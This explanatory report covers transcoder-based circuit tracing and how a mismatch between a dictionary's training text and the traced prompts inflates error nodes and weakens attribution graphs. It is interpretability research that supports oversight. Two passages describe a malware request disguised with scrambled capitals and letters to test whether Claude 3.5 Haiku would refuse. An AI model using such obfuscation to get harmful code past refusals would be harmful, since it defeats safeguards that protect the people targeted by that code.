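# Mismatch between transcoder training data and traced prompts in circuit analysis

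## What does an error node in a circuit trace stand for?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a large language model arrived at a particular output. A researcher takes the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced after a prompt and works backwards through the model's layers to find the internal steps that led to it. This produces a graph for that one prompt, and people can often name its nodes. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) traced Google's Gemma 2 model on a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph had a node for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. The method comes from the AI company Anthropic, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

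The graph describes a substitute for the language model, in which sparse networks called transcoders replace one part of every layer. Researchers train transcoders on a large body of text, but the prompt they later want to explain may be very different, such as a chat message, a request that the model refuses, or a sentence in a rare language. An error node represents whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and the trace stops there.

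### What a transcoder replaces

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps one vector for every token and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and then the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the second step as

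$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the vector after attention.

Inside the MLP, one matrix turns the input into the values of many neurons, a simple nonlinear function transforms each value, and a second matrix turns the results back into a vector of the original length. The layer is hard to explain neuron by neuron because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Neurons are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when one is "on".

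A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. For an input $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, often 32 times longer or more, and each of its entries is a feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ fixes which inputs activate feature $i$, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature adds to the output when active. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the transcoder, so as to minimise

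$$\underbrace{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}}.$$

The reconstruction term penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the layer's output. The sparsity term penalizes feature activation, so that only a few features are active on any one token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Both terms are averages over tokens of the training text, so text outside that set has no effect on the loss.

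Researchers name a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for what those passages have in common. In a blind comparison on one layer of a small model, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features.

That comparison also included 50 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), of which 38 were interpretable. An SAE has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as a transcoder, but it reconstructs its own input activations at one place in the model. It therefore describes what the model represents at that place rather than what a layer computes. This distinction matters because much of the controlled evidence on unfamiliar text concerns SAEs. Both kinds of dictionary (the common name for the set of features in either) learn a limited number of features from a sample of text, so a concept missing from the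 sample is a problem for both. But an SAE's error is a missing piece of a representation, while a transcoder's is a missing piece of a computation, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the true MLP output there, the equations become

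$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where JumpReLU sets to zero any value below a threshold. Training covers all layers jointly, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right).$$

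Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $c$ is another constant. The tanh levels off, so when a feature is already strongly active, more activation adds little to the penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are attractive because they produce shorter graphs. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used per-layer transcoders. The CLT collapsed that chain into features at layer 1. However, a CLT needs a much larger decoder and is somewhat less realistic, since a feature that writes to every later layer has no counterpart in the original model.

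### Building the graph

The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs, and it copies the original rather poorly. With the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model, it gave the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Errors in early layers feed into later ones, so the later transcoders receive inputs unlike any in their training.

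Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt and record everything. Then they freeze two things at their recorded values: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each other position, and the denominators that the model's normalisation steps use to rescale vectors. With these fixed, everything that happens between one MLP and the next is linear. Next they run the transcoders on the recorded inputs and, at each token and layer, compute the leftover

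$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell,$$

which they add back to the transcoder's output as a constant.

The local replacement model now matches the original exactly. Before the first MLP, the two models hold identical vectors. At the first MLP, the local model adds $\hat{y}^1 + e^1 = \hat{y}^1 + (y^1 - \hat{y}^1) = y^1$, the same as the original. The vectors going into the next layer are therefore identical too, and the same cancellation happens at every layer up to the output. This holds however poor $\hat{y}$ is, so an exact match is no evidence that a trace explains anything. For example, a transcoder whose output is always zero would give $e^\ell = y^\ell$ at every layer, and the match would still be exact, with every MLP's contribution in an error term.

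The equality also holds only for the traced prompt, because the error terms are specific to that input (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Even small changes to the internal state make the two models diverge. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after such a change, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers.

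From the local replacement model comes the attribution graph. It has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for each active feature at each position, for the error at each position and layer, and for the candidate output tokens. An edge gives the direct contribution of a source node to a target node. For a source feature $s$ and target feature $t$ it is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t},$$

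that is, the activation of the source, times the match between what it writes and what activates the target. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ collects all the linear routes between the two places, straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention. For an error node the source vector is the error itself, so the edge is $e^{\top} J\, W_{\text{enc},t}$. Because everything is linear, a feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the activation function (plus any bias term). In practice one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target.

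A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The last step is to rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, keep the top ones that together account for 80% of it, and then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains. On Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, this pruning cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

A reader can explain an output by tracing a finished graph backwards. For example, the model output "Austin" partly because a Texas feature was active. That feature's incoming edges show why it was active, and each leads back to another node with incoming edges of its own, until the path reaches a token of the prompt. If the path reaches an error node instead, it ends there. Error nodes "pop out of nowhere", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. A feature has an encoder vector that connects it to earlier nodes, but an error has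 none, because it is calculated as the difference between two recorded vectors rather than from earlier nodes. The original MLP did produce the missing part from its own input, so the error has causes in the model, but the graph does not show them.

An error node stands for the part of one MLP's output, at one token, that the dictionary failed to reproduce. Its size and its effects on later nodes are known exactly, but what it represents and where it came from are not.

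Frozen attention leaves the other main gap in a graph, which is easier to overlook than error nodes. Edges show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it, so a graph can have few errors and still miss the interesting part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph led back to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

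### Scoring the share of error

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph runs through error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas in full. Write $A_{v,u}$ for the edge from node $u$ to node $v$. Take absolute values and divide by the total input to each node, so that every node's incoming edges sum to one:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}.$$

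The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the matrix

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

adds up paths of every length. Its entry $B_{t,u}$ is the total influence of node $u$ on the output token $t$. Followed backwards, every path ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, so the influences of these two groups on the output sum to one. The replacement score is the prompt's share:

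$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{u \in \text{tokens}} B_{t,u}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature, and for the output token, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its direct input that comes from tokens and features and not from errors. Give each feature a weight $w_v$ equal to its total influence on the output, $B_{t,v}$, and give the output token a weight of one. The score is the weighted average of these fractions:

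$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}.$$ Where a graph has several candidate output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influences by the tokens' probabilities.

Completeness and replacement scores can differ a lot. Suppose a single chain runs from a prompt token through four features to the output, and each feature and the output get 90% of their input from the previous node and 10% from an error. Completeness is 0.90, but replacement is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, because a path must avoid errors at all five steps. Replacement falls as chains get longer, which is probably part of why per-layer transcoders do much worse than CLTs on replacement but only slightly worse on completeness. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' example prompts, per-layer transcoders score 0.37 on replacement and 0.78 on completeness, compared with 0.61 and 0.80 for CLTs.

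Published scores with the same name may not be comparable, because they can be calculated differently. The circuit-tracer library outputs the matrix of direct effects, and Hanna and colleagues refer to Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score as a way to analyse it. Neuronpedia, a website where people can run the library without writing code, shows scores with the same two names for the part of the graph a user has selected. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) says in its glossary that these scores count only features the user has grouped, so a low score may just mean that the user left a lot out. Pruning also lowers the scores if the pruned nodes are then counted as errors, as they are when Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to choose a pruning threshold.

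A graph can also have a high replacement score and still be hard to read. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons. Including all of them gives a replacement score of 1.0 and leaves no error, but the nodes are the polysemantic neurons that transcoders were meant to avoid.

### Where the error comes from

Some error remains even when the prompt is just like the training text. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B-Base and tested them on fresh text from the same sources as the training data. Their best CLT left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. In a version with the same number of active features at every layer, the unexplained share was above 40% in layers 15 to 19.

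One reason for the error is that a dictionary with a fixed number of features cannot have one for every concept the model uses. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained share by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error by increasing size alone would require a dictionary about 76 times larger. Another reason is sparsity. A cap on how many features can be active at once forces the transcoder to drop smaller contributions. Doubling the cap lowered the unexplained share by about 9%.

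Unfamiliar input can also cause error nodes. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP only on its training text, so its output may differ from the MLP's on other text. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a CLT with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original MLPs, and so have large errors on other inputs. In one example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write password-stealing malware, with the request scrambled by odd capitals and jumbled letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. The CLT had been trained on both pretraining and finetuning text. They attribute the errors to the strangeness of the prompt, which is plausible, but they did not test this by comparison with a CLT trained on scrambled text.

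Less exotic prompts can also differ from a transcoder's training data. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token of a large collection of text. A chat model is the same model after further training to answer users. Its input is formatted with a chat template, a fixed arrangement of control tokens that mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Ordinary web pages do not contain these tokens, so a transcoder trained on a base model reading web text was trained without either the chat format or the chat model's changed weights. People still use such transcoders on chat models. For example, PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for circuit-tracer, lists a demonstration that runs the instruction-tuned (chat) version of Gemma 2 with base-model transcoders.

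From here on, this report covers the third cause, training-data mismatch. An error node does not indicate which cause produced it. A large error on a chat prompt by itself is weak evidence of mismatch, because the same dictionary may leave a quarter of the variance unexplained even on text like its training data. The useful comparisons hold size and sparsity fixed and change only the text, either by measuring one dictionary on familiar and unfamiliar prompts or by training two dictionaries of the same design on different data.

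## How does the training text decide which features are learned?

A dictionary has too few features for all of a model's concepts, so some concepts get none. Because training minimises the average loss on the training text, a concept that almost never occurs there has almost no effect on which features are learned, even if the model relies on it heavily when it does occur.

### Frequency times savings

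Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this into a small mathematical model of SAE training. Suppose concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss it causes on those tokens when the SAE has $n_i$ features for it. If concepts do not interfere with each other, training amounts to dividing $N$ features among them so as to minimise

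$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

In the simplest case, one feature captures a concept completely. Learning that feature reduces the loss on the concept from 1, which is all reconstruction error, to $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty for one active feature. This lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, which is larger for more common concepts. With $N$ features, the average loss is therefore lowest when each of the $N$ most common concepts has its own feature and rarer concepts have none.

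Concepts also differ in how much they matter to the model. If a feature for concept $i$ reduces the loss by $s_i$ each time the concept is present, it reduces the average loss by $p_i s_i$, and the best dictionary consists of the $N$ features with the largest values of $p_i s_i$. The reduction $s_i$ is the reconstruction error the feature removes minus the sparsity penalty it adds. If the penalty is larger than the error removed, the feature increases the loss, however common the concept is.

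Michaud and colleagues discuss only SAEs, but their argument should carry over to transcoders, whose loss has the same two terms. For an SAE, the saving $s_i$ depends on how strongly the model represents the concept at one place, whereas for a transcoder it depends on how much the concept changes the MLP's output. If a concept doesn't affect the MLP's output at some layer, a transcoder feature for it saves nothing there, even if the concept is prominent in the residual stream.

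As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a concept for cooking recipes is present on 1 in 10,000 tokens of web text, and a concept for the start of an assistant's reply is present on 1 in 10 million. The reply concept has a much larger effect on the model when it occurs.

| Concept | Training text | Frequency | Loss saved when present | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking recipe | Web | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.0005 |
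| Start of a reply | Web | 1 in 10 million | 50 | 0.000005 |
| Start of a reply | Chat | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

On web text, the recipe feature is worth 100 times more than the reply feature, although it saves only a tenth as much each time it activates. On chat text, the reply feature is worth 100 times more than the recipe feature if recipes are as common there as on the web. The language model and the dictionary design are the same in both cases. With these numbers, a training mix with about 1% chat text would make the two features equally valuable.

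When a researcher uses the web-trained dictionary on chat prompts, the missing reply concept comes up once every 1,000 tokens. Each time, the dictionary leaves at least 50 units of squared error that one extra feature would have removed, and the average loss on web text does not show this error.

The model assumes that concepts lie at right angles to each other and that each feature belongs to only one concept. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. The model also leaves out partial coverage, where several common features together describe a rare concept.

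A dictionary may also cover fewer concepts than it has features. Some concepts are continuous, like a position on a circle, and no single feature captures them. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points on a circle, the loss kept falling as they added up to dozens of features, each covering a shorter arc. If such a concept is common, another feature for it can lower the loss more than a first feature for a rare concept. In one simulation where only the most common concept behaved this way, an SAE with 100 million features covered 3 million concepts. It is unclear whether this happens in real language models. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early, which would make the effect on rare concepts small.

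### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how a concept's frequency relates to whether a dictionary has a feature for it. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They searched them for features representing 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

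For each name, they gave the model a short prompt containing the name and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature based on the text that activates it, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations was specifically about the concept. They also counted how often each name appears in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

Chemical elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, and elements that it rarely mentions did not. The larger SAEs had features for rarer concepts. The three SAEs had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, meaning features that activate at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. Many features in the larger SAEs were dead, including about 65% of those in the largest. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a feature if its frequency was slightly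 below one divided by the number of live features. That is a little below one token in 1 million for the smallest SAE and one in 12 million for the largest. The invented reply concept above, at one token in 10 million, would have about an even chance in the largest SAE and a poor chance in the other two.

A model can know a concept that its SAE has no feature for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. The SAE's reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Their example is New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state.

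The result fits the frequency argument well, but it is weaker evidence about mismatch because the SAEs' training text was very similar to the text Anthropic used to pretrain the model. A name that is rare in one is also rare in the other, so the SAEs may have lacked features for rare elements because the model itself represents them weakly. In the formula, $p_i$ and $s_i$ may both be small, and the measurement cannot separate their effects. Templeton and colleagues point out this problem.

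Scaling Monosemanticity also reports apparent evidence against a strong effect of training text. Its SAEs were trained only on text, yet many of their features respond to images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, is active on pictures of the bridge. The training text also contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses, and the paper takes it as a good sign that the method worked anyway. Features for concepts that are common in the training text can evidently work on very unfamiliar input, but this doesn't help with a concept that is too rare in that text to have a feature.

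### Changing only the training text

Training dictionaries on different texts while keeping the language model fixed can separate the two frequencies. The LessWrong post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* does this with SAEs that have 12,288 features each and read from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. For each feature in one SAE, the post finds the feature in another SAE whose decoder vector points in the most similar direction, and counts a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

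When only the random starting weights differed, about 55% of features had a match. When the training text differed, the share was much lower:

| Training texts compared | Features with a match |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of machine-written children's stories, and the other three are broad collections made up largely of web text. Children's stories unsurprisingly produce different features from web pages, but most features also had no match between the Pile and RedPajama, which are both large and varied. Changing the type of SAE or its sparsity had a smaller effect, with match rates mostly between 40% and 60%.

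The same experiments offer some support for the idea that common concepts come first. Between 73% and 89% of the features in a smaller SAE had a match in a larger one trained on the same text, while only 22% to 47% of the features in the larger SAE had a match in the smaller one. This would be expected if a larger dictionary mostly keeps the features of a smaller one and adds new ones.

These percentages don't measure how many concepts a dictionary misses. Nearly half the features fail to match even when the training text is the same, so a feature without a match may just divide up the same concepts differently. The baseline also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritise features that come out the same in every training run, reports an agreement score of about 0.80 between runs on language-model activations,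 where 1 is perfect agreement, and finds that agreement depends on how frequent the features are. The LessWrong post covers one small model, allows several features to match the same one, and does not report how much worse each SAE reconstructs the other's text. It shows that training text has a large effect on which directions an SAE learns, but not how large the resulting errors would be in a trace.

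### Repeated text can change the mechanism

Training text affects more than coverage. It can also change how a transcoder computes an output that it gets right. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer simple enough to write down in full. The layer returns the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

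In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the layer's own solution almost exactly, with one feature for each coordinate's positive values and another for its negative values.

Olah then added a single input that occurs again and again, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, with the contribution

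$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(c\; p^{\top}x - b),$$

where $c$ and $b$ are constants. This "datapoint feature" activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three coordinates also shifted so that they no longer activate on $p$. The original layer has no special treatment of $p$, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer did not.

The sparsity penalty causes this. The layer's own solution needs three active features on $p$, but the datapoint solution needs only one. If each active feature adds about one unit to the penalty, the datapoint feature lowers the penalty by two units on 5% of inputs, or 0.1 units per input on average. The average benefit is again a frequency times a reduction, but here the reduction is in the sparsity penalty rather than in reconstruction error. Olah found that datapoint features need both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and that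 the product of the two determines whether they form.

In the original layer, the first output depends only on the first input, but in the transcoder it depends on the first three inputs when the input is $p$. An attribution graph would therefore wrongly show the second and third inputs as causes of the first output. The error node would be small or absent even though the explanation is wrong, because the transcoder's output is correct. Olah argues that this is a problem for transcoders in particular. For an SAE, any readable set of features that reconstructs the activations is a valid description, but a transcoder can get a layer's outputs right by the wrong method.

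A possible fix is to compare how the two networks respond to small changes as well as what they output. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer,

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

which is cheap to estimate with random vectors. In the toy problem the datapoint feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly off. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small terms to the Jacobian that a good explanation should probably leave out.

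Chat data repeats a lot of text exactly, since every conversation has the same control tokens and many begin with the same system prompt. Adding chat text to a transcoder's training data would make chat concepts more frequent, as in the example with invented numbers, but it might also produce features for entire stock phrases. This second effect is a conjecture, because Olah tested only the toy layer and calls the note very preliminary. A real chat model may also have memorised the stock phrases, in which case a feature for one of them would be faithful.

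### The training texts of published dictionaries

Most published dictionaries are for base models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs mainly on the base versions of Google's Gemma 2, and some on the 9-billion-parameter chat model for comparison. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also uses base models, apart from one chat model with 27 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training CLTs and uses it on the small base model Llama 3.2 1B.

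Releases for chat models are more recent. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each SAE for a base model also has a version finetuned for the chat model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to trace its answers to arithmetic, logic and word problems.

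The table lists the training text for each release. The entries for Llama Scope and the two Gemma Scope releases come from a comparison of open dictionaries by He, Wang and colleagues, which also shows that all three include transcoders.

| Dictionary | Type | Model | Training text | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | CLT | Base | Pretraining text only | Ameisen and colleagues |
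| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | Chat | Pretraining and finetuning text | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE | Chat | Text similar to parts of the pretraining data, without chat format | Templeton and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope | SAE and transcoder | Mostly base, some chat | Google's own, unpublished | Lieberum and colleagues; He, Wang and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | SAE and transcoder | Base and chat | Google's own, unpublished | *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*; He, Wang and colleagues |
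| Llama Scope | SAE and transcoder | Base | SlimPajama | He, Shu and colleagues; He, Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | SAE | Base, one chat | Alibaba's own pretraining data, unpublished | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | SAE | Chat | FineWeb-Edu | He, Wang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Transcoder | Chat | RedPajama-V2, without start-of-sequence tokens; a second version also on chat logs | Zhao and colleagues |
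| CLT-Forge | CLT | Base | OpenWebText | Draye and colleagues |

Several of these dictionaries were trained on a chat model's activations on ordinary text. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages filtered for educational content, so it probably contains even less casual conversation than the web as a whole. He, Wang and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on a held-out tenth of the same FineWeb-Edu sample. Their scores therefore measure how well the SAEs reconstruct a chat model's activations on educational web pages, not on a user's question.

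When a company does not publish a dictionary's training text, outsiders cannot count how often a concept occurs in it, so they do not know the $p_i$ in the frequency argument. They can only find out whether the dictionary suits a certain kind of prompt by measuring its error on such prompts.

The amount of text matters too, since a feature needs examples to form. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of features. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear about 30 times in the 300 million tokens that Draye and colleagues used to train their Llama CLT, about 300 times in the 3 billion that Ameisen and colleagues used for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and about 1,600 times in the 16 billion they used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. CLTs trained on the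 same mix of text can therefore differ greatly in their coverage of rare concepts.

Some training procedures make rare concepts even harder to learn. To avoid wasting features, Zhao and colleagues added a loss term to reactivate any feature that had been inactive for 10 million tokens. If a concept occurs at random, once every 10 million tokens on average, about 37% of the gaps between occurrences are longer than 10 million tokens. A working feature for that concept would look dead during those gaps, and the extra term might push it towards a more common concept. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

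Researchers also discard some activations before training. Zhao and colleagues ran the model with its usual start-of-sequence token, a marker at the beginning of every input, but excluded the activations on that token because they made training unstable. *Qwen-Scope* excludes activations of extreme size, which in two of its models occur mostly on the first token. Because Zhao and colleagues' transcoders were never trained on the token that begins every prompt, a large error node there would be unsurprising whatever the prompt is about.

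## What happens to the graph when a feature is missing?

If a transcoder has no feature for a concept, the concept still affects the graph. The features and the error node always add up to what the MLP wrote. If the concept contributed a vector $v$ to that output, $v$ has to be somewhere in the sum. There are four possible outcomes:

- All of $v$ goes into the error node.
- A coarser feature stands in for the missing one. A dictionary with no feature for malware requests may, for example, have one for computer security in general.
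- Many weakly active features each account for a small part of $v$.
- A feature activates whose label is wrong for this prompt, because researchers named it from text in which it had a different role.

Real prompts probably produce a mix of these outcomes. Only the error node plainly shows that something is missing, because coarser features, weak features and wrong labels all look like ordinary parts of an explanation.

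The same gap can produce different graphs, depending on which other features are in the dictionary. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and the closest feature writes in a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it. At the activation that fits best, this feature reproduces $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the squared length of $v$ and leaves 36% to the error node. If the dictionary instead has 16 features at right angles to each other, each with a similarity of 0.2 to $v$, together they also reproduce $16 \times 0.2^2$, or 64%. The error is the same size, but the first graph contains a single plausible feature and the second contains 16 weakly active ones.

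The sparsity penalty influences which outcome occurs. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, the best activation for a feature with similarity $c$ is $\max(0,\, c - \lambda/2)$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the coarse feature has an activation of 0.6, but the 16 weak features all drop to zero and all of $v$ becomes error. This assumes that the transcoder finds the best activations for every input. A real encoder applies fixed weights learned from its training text, so on an unfamiliar prompt it may activate features that match $v$ poorly or are unrelated to it.

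### A small refusal graph

Suppose that a chat model refuses a request, and the graph has just one feature, for refusal, between the prompt and the output. The output token gets 0.7 of its input from the refusal feature and 0.3 from error. The refusal feature gets 0.2 of its input from the prompt's tokens and 0.8 from error. Only one path runs from the prompt to the output without starting at an error, so the replacement score is

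$$0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14.$$

For completeness, the output token has weight 1 and an explained fraction of 0.7. The refusal feature has weight 0.7, its influence on the output, and an explained fraction of 0.2. The score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{0.84}{1.7} \approx 0.49.$$

Now suppose that a dictionary trained on more suitable text raises the two explained fractions to 0.8 and 0.7.

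| | Poorly matched dictionary | Better-matched dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Output's input from the refusal feature | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Refusal feature's input from tokens | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Completeness score | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The replacement score quadruples, while completeness rises by about half. With the poorly matched dictionary, the graph shows that the model refused because a refusal feature was active, but it mostly omits the words that activated the feature. Errors account for 0.86 of the influence on the output, 0.30 directly and 0.56 through the refusal feature. Better features for the request would therefore improve the trace most, although some of the direct input to the output is also unexplained.

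Completeness depends on where the gap is. In the earlier example of a chain of four features, every step is 90% explained. If one feature instead gets 90% of its input from error, the replacement score falls from 0.59 to 0.07, whichever feature it is. Completeness falls from 0.90 to 0.56 if that feature is next to the output, but only to 0.77 if it is next to the prompt. A missing feature early in the computation can therefore cut off almost the whole trace while completeness stays fairly high. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking" and expect it to affect per-layer transcoders more than CLTs, because chains in per-layer transcoders have more links.

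If a coarser feature replaces the missing one and has the same edges, neither score changes. The scores also stay the same if 20 features replace the single refusal feature, provided that each contributes 0.035 of the output's input and has the same share of error in its own input as the refusal feature did. However, pruning ranks nodes by influence, so it would tend to remove these weak features first.

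An irrelevant feature can even improve the scores. Suppose an MLP contributes 1 unit to the refusal feature's input and no transcoder feature accounts for it, so the error node supplies all of it. If an irrelevant feature then activates and contributes 2 units, the error node must contribute −1 to keep the total at 1. The scores use absolute values, so the irrelevant feature gets two-thirds of the credit and the error node gets one-third. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the option of setting negative edges to zero, which would give the irrelevant feature all the credit.

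A CLT with lower reconstruction error does not always have a higher replacement score. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison of CLT designs, one using JumpReLU left 32% of the variance unexplained and had an average replacement score of 0.589. A design with a fixed number of active features at each layer left 28% unexplained but scored 0.577. They attribute the JumpReLU version's higher score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token compared with 360, which gives influence more paths through the graph.

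### The refusal that Anthropic could not trace

The small refusal graph resembles a real case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled malware request. The request asked for an office macro that finds passwords and sends them elsewhere, with "passwords" written as "pASWORdS".

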